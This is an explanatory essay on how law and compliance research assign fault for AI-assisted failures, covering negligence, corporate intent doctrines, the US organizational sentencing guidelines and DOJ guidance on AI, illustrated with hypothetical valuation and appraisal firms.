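# Individual error and organizational fault in AI-assisted failures

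## How the law separates a person's error from an organization's fault

An AI-assisted failure is a harm or serious error in work that an AI system partly produced, shaped or carried out. Examples include a lawyer's brief with invented citations and an arrest made after a false face-recognition match. Somebody then has to determine whether one person made a mistake or the organization had arranged the work so that such a failure was bound to happen eventually. Courts were dividing blame between people and organizations long before AI, and the rules available to them now are largely those they developed for railways, banks and supermarkets.

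An invented case shows how those rules differ. A clerk at a property valuation firm has an AI system draft a report for a client. The draft contains a false figure for a building's yearly rent. The clerk misses the error and sends the report to the client, who relies on the figure and loses $50,000. The clerk might be liable for that loss. The employer might be liable too, either simply because it answers for its clerks' errors or because of its own organizational process, meaning the standing arrangements (permissions, review, training, staffing, targets, monitoring) through which the report passed.

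An AI system cannot answer for a failure, in law or in practice. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the law treats an AI system as property with no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that engineers can retrain a system or switch it off after a failure, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, so the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

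### Who pays, and who was at fault

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes negligence as a failure to take proper care that causes harm to someone else. The victim has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, a causal link that is not too remote, and an injury. The usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, which can be stricter than what people actually do. Common practice alone therefore doesn't excuse a clerk who skims drafts like everyone else in the office, or a firm that, like its competitors, doesn't check them.

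Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for a wrong done by an employee at work, whether or not the employer was careless. A client harmed by a clerk's error has to prove only that the clerk was negligent and was doing the job at the time. Direct organizational negligence is an organization's own failure to take reasonable care in how it sets up, staffs or supervises work. To prove this, the client instead needs evidence of how many reports each clerk had to get through in a day, what training the clerks had, and whether there had been earlier complaints. Lawyers call such complaints notice, because the organization knew from them, or should have known, that a failure was likely.

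The client can collect the $50,000 only once and will naturally pursue the easier claim. If the clerk was plainly careless, the vicarious claim is enough. The firm or its insurer pays in full, and nobody has to find out that the clerk had four minutes per report. The payment may end the matter for the client, but it does not settle whether a regulator should impose a fine or a manager should dismiss the clerk.

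If the clerk instead did everything a reasonable clerk could do in four minutes, the clerk was not negligent. There is then no wrong to attribute to the employer, and the client has only the direct claim left. Vicarious liability requires a careless employee, but a bad process can cause harm even when every employee is careful. It also requires the worker to be an employee, and Choi raises the possibility that AI companies could disclaim responsibility by classing many of their workers as independent contractors.

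Two further limits on negligence claims affect the false figure. Careless conduct that injures nobody is not actionable negligence (Choi's example is a driver who runs a red light and hits no one), so a firm with a very poor review process is not liable in tort if no one is injured. American courts also often dismiss negligence claims where the only injury is lost money, leaving the parties to whatever their contract provides. Exceptions include professional malpractice, and a minority of courts allow recovery where the loss can be kept within identifiable bounds. Neither limit would apply if the clerk had sent out a wrong drug dose that hurt a patient.

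### The price of a check

How much care is reasonable? A common answer is the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose one in 2,000 of the valuation firm's reports contains an error that costs a client $50,000, and a $10 check would catch it. For a single report, P × L is $50,000 divided by 2,000, or $25, which is more than the check costs, so the firm should run it. The firm sends out 100,000 reports a year. Without checks, 50 of them would contain errors, causing $2.5 million in losses, while checking every report would cost $1 million.

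The ratio is the same for one report as for 100,000, but the firm can see a pattern that a single clerk can't. A clerk who handles 20 reports a day will meet a bad one about once in 100 working days, and may well conclude from experience that the drafts are fine. Across all its clerks, the firm has about one error a week. A clerk may therefore be excused for missing one error, but the firm's decision not to check is much harder to excuse.

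Suppose next that the firm does pay for the check, and that its clerks catch 49 errors out of 50. One still gets through each year and costs a client $50,000. The remaining loss is 50 cents per report, so a second $10 check would cost more than it saved, and on the Hand formula nobody was negligent. The bad report could be identical to one from a firm with no checks, so nobody can tell from the report alone whether the firm was negligent.

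A check that catches a share *c* of the errors saves $25 × *c* per report, so a $10 check is worth having only if it catches more than 40 percent of them. Human checks of AI drafts may fall short of that. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, collects evidence that people over-trust automated output and lose their alertness when a system is nearly always right. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide towards a blocked exit even though it had already malfunctioned. If a clerk's glance at a fluent draft catches only 30 percent of the errors, the check saves $7.50 and costs $10. The firm may still be at fault, because another precaution may pass the test, such as software that compares each figure with its source or fewer reports per clerk. Htin proposes that courts treat a deployer (the organization that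 puts an AI system to use) as negligent if it installs a human checker without designing the job around what human attention can do, but this is not settled law. Without a rule like this, the checker can end up as what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control.

The weak point of this arithmetic is that litigants seldom know P. Htin thinks B can be just as hard to know when the AI system detects things no human can see, as with some medical images, and that courts then fall back on hindsight. B is easier to estimate for a rent figure, which anyone can look up. The missing number there is the error rate, and the firm is best placed to find it. A trial check of 10,000 reports would cost $100,000 and find about five errors, enough for a rough but useful estimate.

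### Finding a state of mind

Unlike negligence, fraud and many crimes require bad intent, and an organization has no mind in which to look for it. Courts have found at least four substitutes for a mind. Their results differ most in a case like the clerk's, where the person nearest the failure is junior and others made the decisions that mattered.

American federal courts apply the broadest rule. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"), the intent of any employee acting within the scope of the job counts as the company's. Mukherjee and Chang trace the rule's use in criminal law to a 1909 Supreme Court decision against the New York Central railroad. If the clerk made an honest mistake, there is no intent to attribute to the firm. But if the clerk noticed the false figure and sent the report anyway to meet a deadline, the law treats the firm as having knowingly sent it, even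 if company policy forbade it. The firm's efforts to prevent the misconduct don't change its guilt, though they can affect the prosecutor's choices or the sentence.

English judges went nearly to the other extreme in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A poster in a Tesco window offered washing powder at 2s. 11d. The evening before the offence, an assistant found the cheap packs sold out, filled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s. 11d., and didn't tell the manager, Mr. Clement. The next morning Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in the store's check book without looking at the shelf. A pensioner paid the higher price and complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25. The statute gave a defence to anyone who could show that the offence was due to "another person" and that they had themselves taken all reasonable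 precautions. The Lords allowed Tesco's appeal on that ground. Lord Reid reasoned that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act *as* the company, as does anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its functions, but a shop manager who carries out orders from above does not. Clement was therefore another person, and Tesco had a proper system of supervision through its hierarchy of inspectors, controllers and regional directors.

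The magistrates also found that Clement had filled in the book's entries for the earlier days of that week only after the inspector's visit, which is hard to reconcile with that last conclusion. So the written control had been blank for days, in a shop that a branch inspector visited weekly. The Lords accepted the existing finding that the system was proper. Counsel for the prosecution had warned that an owner running a single shop would be convicted on the same facts while Tesco escaped, which would mean "one law for the rich and another for the poor". An MP made the same complaint in Parliament six weeks later, saying nobody had imagined that a large concern could escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

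This rule would protect the valuation firm. Neither a mistake nor a lie by the clerk would count as the firm's, and a department head's decision to drop the review step may not either if that person was three levels below the board. British legislators have since widened corporate liability. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that an earlier statute made companies liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to every offence. The change took effect on June 29, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Business crime*. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organization's activities or in deciding how to manage them,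 and that reasonable preventive procedures are no defence. The department head may well qualify, but the clerk would not. Prosecutors still have to find one guilty individual, although that person can now be less senior.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, considered whether a company can be guilty when no individual employee knew enough to be. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed one teller between two and four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The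 bank objected that this would convict it of having poor internal communications. The appeal judges answered that large companies routinely divide knowledge among employees and cannot use that division as a defense.

In the clerk's case, someone in IT knows that the drafting system makes up a rent figure when the source file is missing. Someone in records knows that the file for this building is missing. The clerk knows that the report has gone out. None of them has reason to worry, but if their knowledge is pooled, the firm "knows" that it has sent a client a made-up number.

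The bank's protest still has force, because pooling employees' knowledge comes close to treating a careless organization as a knowing one. The protest is partly answered by the fact that the jurors could not pool intent in the same way. To find the bank willful, they needed either an employee who had willfully failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference". On indifference, the judge directed them to the bank's process, meaning what it had done to teach its staff the rule, check on them, respond to warnings and carry out its own policies. There was also plain evidence of individual knowledge, since a former teller testified that one head teller had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet the bank was found guilty on 31 counts, while that head teller, a second head teller and McDonough were acquitted. Juries give no reasons, but the split verdict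 is consistent with a jury that blamed the institution.

Australian judges have gone furthest in inferring a state of mind from the process itself. The High Court of Australia's *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which also decided an appeal by Productivity Partners, concerned a training college whose students borrowed their fees from the government. For a few months in 2015, the college removed two controls from its enrolment process. These controls had reduced a known risk that recruiting agents would sign up people who were unsuitable or did not know what they were signing, leaving them with a debt and no benefit from it. The court held that this system of conduct was unconscionable and that the acting chief executive was also liable, as someone knowingly concerned in it. The finding against the system therefore did not shield the individual from liability.

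Part of the reasoning draws on "systems intentionality", a theory developed by the Australian law professor Elise Bant. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that companies show their states of mind through the systems they run, even if the manual says otherwise. The college's controls had led about half the students to withdraw before their fees fell due, and its earnings rose sharply once they were gone. Bant gives the example of a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. A single batch may have been caused by a broken food processor, but a cook who produces pancakes every week and changes nothing means to make pancakes. Bant would therefore require the company to prove that it made a mistake, and would count automated tools, including their default settings, as part of the system. An employee's private thoughts hardly matter as long as they did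 the job as designed.

On this view, a single false rent figure, promptly corrected, looks like a mistake. A firm that sends out 100,000 unchecked reports, hears of an error every week and carries on has made errors part of how it works. American civil rights law has a comparable idea in "pattern or practice", a finding that wrongful conduct was an organization's regular way of operating. Justice Edelman, one of the judges in the Australian case, reasoned that the college could act intentionally without wanting unsuitable students for their own sake, since it chose them as a means to profit. The valuation firm makes nothing from false figures. It saves $1 million by not checking, and the errors are a by-product, so "indifference" or "recklessness" seems a better word than "intention".

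The theory's scope is also unsettled. Bant is arguing for her own model and accepts that the court endorsed it only in part. Justice Gordon adopted the approach, and Cheong, writing on English company law, counts two other judges as supporting the relevant reasoning. Justice Edelman's narrower version covers systems built with senior people's authority, so it could exclude a bad habit that developed informally among staff. Cheong finds no stable framework in England for fault spread through an organization.

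### Errors as causes and errors as symptoms

Safety researchers had drawn a similar distinction. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the British psychologist James Reason contrasted a person approach with a system approach. On the person approach, errors come from forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and the remedy is to retrain, warn or discipline whoever made them. On the system approach, people will make mistakes in even the best organizations, so the remedy is to change their working conditions and build defences that catch the remaining mistakes. Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, made by the people working directly with the system, and others are latent conditions, left by earlier decisions about staffing, time or design.

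In the Tesco case, the cheap packs sold faster than anyone expected, the shop assistant said nothing, Clement mistook four empty cases for full ones, and the check book was a formality. Someone taking the person approach would blame only Clement, while someone taking the system approach would ask how a manager with some 60 staff and thousands of lines to watch was supposed to check every special offer each morning. The prosecution had argued roughly the same point.

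Reason's account explains accidents but does not settle who is at fault. Latent conditions do little to excuse a clerk who saw the false figure and sent it anyway. For honest errors, Reason favoured a substitution test, which asks whether another equally qualified person in the same position would probably have done the same. The valuation firm could apply this test to its own records. If its 50 errors are spread evenly over 20 clerks, replacing any one of them will change little. If 40 of the errors come from one desk, the problem is probably at that desk, though the firm might also have to explain why nobody acted sooner.

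### Why hold both liable

Economists of law reach the same two-level view by studying incentives. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman set out the case for holding firms liable alongside the employees who do wrong. The threat of personal liability deters employees only up to the value of what they own, and few clerks could pay $50,000, let alone $2.5 million. The firm can pay, and it also sets the targets and decides on the checks, so if it bears the loss, it has a reason to spend $1 million to avoid losing $2.5 million. If the firm alone were liable, an employee tempted to cheat would have only dismissal to fear.

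The well-known objection, which Arlen had worked out a few years earlier, is that strict corporate liability can punish a firm for investigating its own wrongdoing. Suppose ten clerks are knowingly sending out false figures, the firm faces a $200,000 penalty for each case, and the authorities would discover one case in ten on their own. A firm that does nothing expects to pay $200,000. If it runs an audit that stops five of the clerks and exposes the other five cases, it halves the wrongdoing but pays $1 million. The trial check of 10,000 reports has the same drawback in a negligence suit, because its results put the firm on notice.

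Arlen and Kraakman proposed making the penalty depend on what the firm did about misconduct. Mukherjee and Chang describe Arlen's later work similarly, as duty-based liability calibrated to how much a firm invests in monitoring and policing itself. In the example, a firm that audits and reports would come out ahead only if the penalty per case fell below $40,000, a discount of more than 80 percent, even before counting the cost of the audit. A complete defence for firms with good procedures would reward them for looking for misconduct, but courts would then have to distinguish a working system from a record of checks filled in afterwards. For federal crimes, the US Sentencing Commission chose a middle course in which the company remains guilty but a culpability score raises or lowers its fine, based partly on what it had done to prevent and report the offence.

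## The US sentencing guidelines for organizations

Under *respondeat superior*, a federal court can convict a company of almost any crime that an employee commits on the job, so a conviction is weak evidence that the company was badly run. The difference between a company with one dishonest employee and a dishonest company matters mainly when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and when a judge sets the fine.

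Judges use Chapter Eight of the federal sentencing guidelines to set fines for companies and other organizations, including unions, pension funds and local governments. They must calculate the fine range under the chapter but may depart from it. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), an organization's agents include independent contractors, so a company gains no advantage here by using contractors instead of employees. But an agent must be an individual, which an AI system is not, and an organization can be punished only if a human being has committed a crime.

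Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, trace the chapter to criticism in a 1980s Senate report that white-collar offenders could write off small fines as a cost of doing business. The Commission's first draft, in 1986, offered two ways to set a fine. One was an economic approach based on the harm done and the likelihood of detection, and the other was based on the organization's culpability and ability to pay. The version that took effect in November 1991 uses elements of both. The seriousness of the crime determines a base fine, which is multiplied by an amount that depends on the organization's culpability score.

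### From base fine to culpability score

The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Gain includes money saved. In the Commission's example, a defense contractor that skips product tests gains what the tests would have cost. If the valuation firm had told its clients that a person checked every report, the $1 million a year it saved by not checking would probably count as gain.

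Every organization starts with 5 points, and the largest addition is for the involvement of its leaders. If the organization, or the unit where the crime happened, has at least 5,000 employees, the judge adds 5 points when a senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it, or when tolerance of the crime was pervasive among people with substantial authority. The addition is 4 points with at least 1,000 employees and 3 with at least 200. Smaller organizations get 2 points if they have at least 50 employees and 1 if they have at least 10, and only one person with substantial authority needs to have been involved, such as a plant manager or somebody who can approve large contracts. The Commission scaled the points by size partly because it sees a professional manager's involvement as a breach of trust. It also reasoned that the risk of other crimes is greater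 when managers of a large organization widely tolerate one.

Under the guidelines, a person is willfully ignorant of an offense if they fail to investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to do so. Suppose clients complain three times that AI-written reports describe buildings that no longer exist, and the executive in charge investigates none of the complaints. If staff were faking the reports, the executive's inaction may add as much to the organization's culpability score as faking them personally would have.

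The remaining additions are smaller. A company gets 2 points if it offends within five years of a criminal conviction for similar misconduct, or of civil or administrative rulings on two or more separate instances of it. It gets 1 point if the gap is between five and ten years. Violating a court order adds 2 points, and so does violating probation by repeating the misconduct. Any other probation violation adds 1 point. Obstructing the investigation adds 3.

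A company can lower its score in two ways. Having an effective compliance program, meaning an internal system for preventing, detecting and correcting violations of law, takes off 3 points. Reporting the crime takes off 5, if the company reports promptly and before a government investigation is imminent, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. A company that cooperates and accepts responsibility without having reported the crime gets 2 points off, and one that only accepts responsibility gets 1.

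The total can range from −3 to 17, but the multipliers don't change below 0 or above 10. A judge may still consider a more extreme score when choosing a fine within the range.

| Culpability score | Minimum multiplier | Maximum multiplier | Fine on a $10 million base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 | $20–40 million |
| 9 | 1.80 | 3.60 | $18–36 million |
| 8 | 1.60 | 3.20 | $16–32 million |
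| 7 | 1.40 | 2.80 | $14–28 million |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.40 | $12–24 million |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | $10–20 million |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | $8–16 million |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | $6–12 million |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | $4–8 million |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | $2–4 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 | 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |

The guidelines add points for what particular people did, knew or chose not to find out, not for a badly designed process. A company with no compliance program only misses the 3-point reduction, although the judge should consider the program's absence when choosing a fine within the range.

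### The same fraud at two companies

A hypothetical appraisal company with 6,000 employees charges mortgage lenders for reports based on a visit to each building, but nobody visited some of the buildings, and an AI system made up their descriptions. The base fine is $10 million, which corresponds to offense level 28 in the 2025 table. An inflation adjustment scheduled for November 1, 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026) moves $10 million to level 27, but the 2025 table still applies to crimes committed before that date.

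In the bad version, the head of the appraisal division knows about the fake visits and keeps quiet because the company saves on travel. The division head is a senior person in a company of more than 5,000 people, so the score is 5 + 5 = 10. The company has no compliance program and doesn't cooperate, so the fine range is $20–40 million, twice what it would be if the division head hadn't known.

In the good version, a single appraiser with no authority over anyone fakes the visits to meet a quota and hides it from the managers. The company's auditors, who routinely compare reports with building-entry records, notice that the appraiser was never there. The company tells prosecutors before anyone outside suspects anything, hands over the AI system's logs and accepts responsibility. The score is 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 and the range is $0.5–2 million, though the lenders may have received the same false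 reports in both versions.

Most of the reduction comes from reporting. If the company in the good version had reported the fraud without having an effective program, its score would have been 0 and its fine range would have been the same. Without the audit, though, it would probably have had nothing to report. A company that has a program but neither reports nor cooperates scores 2 and faces a fine of $4–8 million, 60 percent less than the $10–20 million for the starting score. That cut would be too small to solve the problem Arlen identified, because in the earlier example a firm gained from investigating itself only if the penalty fell by more than 80 percent. Going from 5 to 0 cuts the minimum fine by 95 percent and the maximum by 90 percent, which is enough, at least on those numbers.

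Besides imposing a fine, the court must order the company to compensate the lenders where practicable, and it adds to the fine any gain the company still holds. General federal law usually limits a company's fine to twice the gain or loss, or $500,000 per felony if that is more. If the $10 million is what the lenders lost, the judge in the bad version might not be able to fine the company more than $20 million.

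### What counts as an effective program

The 3-point reduction depends on a section of the chapter called §8B2.1. The Commission created it in 2004 from what had been commentary, after Congress ordered a review of the guidelines in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The new section added a duty to promote a culture of ethical conduct and extended compliance training to the top of the organization. At a minimum, an organization needs:

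1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior person responsible for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority;
4. practical training for directors, managers and staff, and for outside agents where appropriate;
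5. monitoring and auditing, regular evaluation of the program, and a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation;
6. incentives to follow the program, and discipline both for committing crimes and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent them;
7. a reasonable response to any crime it discovers, including changes to the program if necessary.

The organization must also reassess its risks from time to time and adjust all seven compliance program requirements to match. Small organizations can meet these requirements informally. Their managers might train employees at staff meetings and monitor them by walking around.

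A compliance program can qualify even though it missed the crime, because the test is whether it is "generally effective". But if similar misconduct recurs, the Commission treats that as a reason to doubt that the organization took reasonable steps, which is close to Bant's reasoning about repeated mistakes. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for how much misconduct a program must catch.

However good its program looks, a company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime to the authorities. A company with at least 200 employees also loses it if a senior person was involved in the crime. If the person involved was less senior but had substantial authority, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise. In 2010 the Commission made an exception to the rules on involvement. A company can keep the credit if its compliance officer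 reports directly to the board, the program found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly reported it, and nobody running the program was involved. For the appraisal company whose division head knew about the fraud, reporting it would lower the score from 10 to 5. The exception would lower the score further to 2, which would reduce the fine range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

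### What prosecutors ask about AI

Prosecutors also assess compliance programs, usually long before a judge does, using a Justice Department handbook called *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Its fifth version, dated September 23, 2024, introduced detailed guidance on AI (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*, 2024).

Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes Nicole Argentieri, then head of the department's Criminal Division, as saying that prosecutors want to know what technology a company and its employees use, and whether the company has assessed the risks and taken appropriate steps to reduce them. Her example of a risk was false approvals and documents generated by AI, which is close to what happened at the appraisal company. Under the handbook, prosecutors also ask what baseline of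 human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, and how it monitors and enforces accountability for AI use. A company that answers that someone reviews the output should expect to explain what that person can catch.

The handbook seems to have remained in use after the change of administration in 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities*, the department continued to stress the handbook's importance, and in March 2026 *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still based its advice to companies on the 2024 text.

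On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo that creates no new legal duties. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI has authority to do, what tools they use to track its risks, and how managers hear about incidents and respond to them. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that devoted appropriate attention and resources to AI even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Detecting the misconduct early enough for the company to fix the problem and report itself is strong evidence that the program was working.

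According to the memo, technical permissions and an instruction to follow the law do not by themselves make a program effective. So the appraisal company would get little credit for instructing its AI system not to make false reports if nobody ever compared the reports with the entry records. Prosecutors also have a lot of discretion. They "may" credit a program, but a company can't know in advance that they will.

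### Whether to charge at all

A company with a very low culpability score may never need it, because prosecutors may decline to charge the company. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes a Department of Justice policy issued on March 10, 2026, the first to cover all of the department's criminal work except antitrust. The department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, updated in July 2026, says prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate the victims.

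A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for this will normally get a non-prosecution agreement, in which it accepts conditions and prosecutors don't pursue a conviction. Its fine is then 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the guideline range. In any other case, prosecutors decide for themselves what to do.

The appraisal company in the good version would therefore probably pay no fine. If investigators had instead called before its auditors noticed anything, and it had then cooperated fully, accepted responsibility and fixed the problem, its score would still affect what it paid, even though no judge would sentence it. With an effective program, its score would be 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, the bottom of the range would be $500,000, and it would pay between $125,000 and $250,000. Without a program, its score would be 3, the bottom of the range would be $6 million, and it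 would pay between $1.5 million and $3 million.

The kind of crime also matters at this stage, along with how the company was run. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* covers an October 2026 memo directing prosecutors to give great weight to a new list of factors in corporate fraud cases, including whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses. The Justice Department's new Fraud Division is still supposed to follow the broader policies on corporate enforcement, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

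### Why almost nobody earns the reduction

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in fiscal years 1992 to 2021. Grilli and colleagues found that 11 of them received the reduction for an effective compliance program, and that 89.6 percent had no program of any kind. Only 1.5 percent received the 5-point reduction for reporting themselves.

The 11 should be compared with a total smaller than 4,946, because courts calculate a culpability score only for certain crimes. The fine formula doesn't cover environmental offenses, for example. But even if only a third of the 4,946 had scores, the 11 would be about 0.7 percent of that third.

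More recent figures are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers the 36 organizations with culpability scores in fiscal 2025. It lists 35 as having no compliance program and one as having an effective program. The table has no category for ineffective programs, so some of the 35 may have had one. None of the 36 received credit for self-reporting, although 15 cooperated with the investigation.

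Prosecutors' choices alone could explain why so few convicted companies have compliance programs, so the figures don't show that programs prevent crime or that courts rarely grant the promised credit. Grilli and colleagues suggest only that the lack of an effective program may contribute to prosecutions. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one employee who commits the same fraud, and half of the companies have good programs. Prosecutors settle with or decline to charge 490 of the 500 companies with programs and convict the other 10. They convict 250 of the 500 without programs. Only 10 of the 260 convicted companies, about 4 percent, had a program, even though the programs in this example prevented no crime.

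The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* counts only convictions. It leaves out deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors postpone or forgo a prosecution. Even in 2025, a low year by recent standards, companies paid about $1.3 billion under such agreements, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*.

Two other factors probably keep the number down. In 24 of the 36 scored cases, the organization got points for its leaders' involvement or tolerance, which usually rules out credit for a program or creates a presumption against it. Most convicted organizations are also small, and 66 percent of the 110 sentenced in fiscal 2025 had fewer than 50 employees. At a firm of that size, the owner may well have committed the crime personally, so there is no rogue employee to distinguish from the organization. Individuals don't generally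 escape charges either, since prosecutors separately indicted at least one related person in 62 percent of the 110 cases.

### Failures that are not crimes

Chapter Eight applies only after a conviction for a felony or a serious misdemeanor, and most AI-assisted failures are not crimes. A clerk who overlooks a false rent figure has not committed a crime, and neither has a firm that gives the clerk four minutes per report. A lawyer who trusts an invented citation usually has not either. As Smalley reports, the December 2026 memo confirms that unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness.

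The valuation firm sends out 50 false figures a year because it has decided not to pay for checks. If it tells its clients this, it probably has no culpability score, however poor its process is. If it instead assures them that a person has checked every report, it may be committing fraud, and only then would a court have reason to ask whether its compliance program was effective.

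## What research shows about whether compliance programs work

A judge or prosecutor who gives a company credit for its compliance program treats the program as evidence of how careful the company was. That is reasonable only if programs reduce misconduct, or at least differ between careful and careless companies. Researchers have been testing both ideas since the 1980s, and so far the mere existence of a program looks like weak evidence of care.

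### Cosmetic compliance

The best-known skeptical account is *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec. Krawiec argues that codes of conduct, training sessions and hotlines are easy to display and copy, but that courts and other outsiders can rarely tell, especially after an offense, whether they changed anybody's behavior. If courts reduce a firm's liability for having these programs, a firm that profits from breaking the law can adopt them and keep doing so. Honest firms have to adopt them too, because a court will hold their absence against the firm when an employee does wrong. The result is too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programs that may do nothing. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but the argument holds as long as some don't and courts can't tell which.

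Suppose the valuation firm adds a box to its software that clerks must tick to confirm they have reviewed a draft. The box costs $20,000 a year, compared with $1 million for real checks, and produces 100,000 signed confirmations of review. If a court gives both the same credit, the firm saves $980,000 by choosing the box.

Krawiec found something similar in sexual harassment law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense to some claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies they offered. The Court never said a written policy was enough, but some lower courts treated a policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient. In *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000), the plaintiff had complained informally to three managers. Those complaints might have put a company without a policy on notice, but the court held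 that Publix did not know about the harassment because the plaintiff hadn't used the channels its policy specified.

### What the main studies found

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of program that the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that these programs deter violations. In the most recent, from 2002, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programs with their records of workplace-safety violations over time. The programs made no difference to violations in general. The only robust result was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations. Managers are especially likely to know about such violations, so the researchers speculated that some companies use programs to hide management's involvement or to reduce the company's liability for deliberate lawbreaking.

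That reading is possible, but a bad record could also lead a company to set up a program. A company that inspectors have caught twice, for example, has good reason to start one.

The other two studies have the same weakness. M. Cash Mathews examined the actions that four federal agencies brought against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation had more violations. Mathews suggested that this may be because executives at law-abiding companies feel less need to convince anyone. In *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), McKendall and a coauthor studied 80 US industrial companies and found that detected serious violations of environmental law were more frequent in less profitable industries. This suggests that financial pressure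 may matter at least as much as the contents of an ethics manual.

If programs have so little effect, one reason may be that most are incomplete. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's 2,500 largest employers about their systems for complying with competition and consumer law. They asked yes-or-no questions about 21 elements of a good system, and called the overall effort "partial, symbolic and half-hearted." Of the firms that replied, 91 percent had a defined way of handling customer complaints, which a business would want anyway. Only 45 percent had a written compliance policy, 17 percent had outside professionals audit them systematically for breaches, and 12 percent had disciplined anyone for breaking the policy in the previous five years. Nearly half had no more than a quarter of the elements.

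Their survey also contains some evidence that compliance programs are not purely cosmetic. Firms with more of the formal elements also reported doing more in practice to comply, although the same person usually answered both sets of questions. Firms that the regulator had investigated had more complete systems, except for complaints handling, which fits the suspicion that firms often adopt programs after getting into trouble.

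Studies of particular elements of compliance programs report more favorable results. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2015), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behavior than before. The study covered only one bank, however, and something else might have changed there in those two years. Research on workplace equality is less encouraging. *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020) describes a study of corporate diversity measures that found modest benefits from some and no effect or a negative one from many others. Reviews by the federal agency that polices government contractors did increase the representation of minorities.

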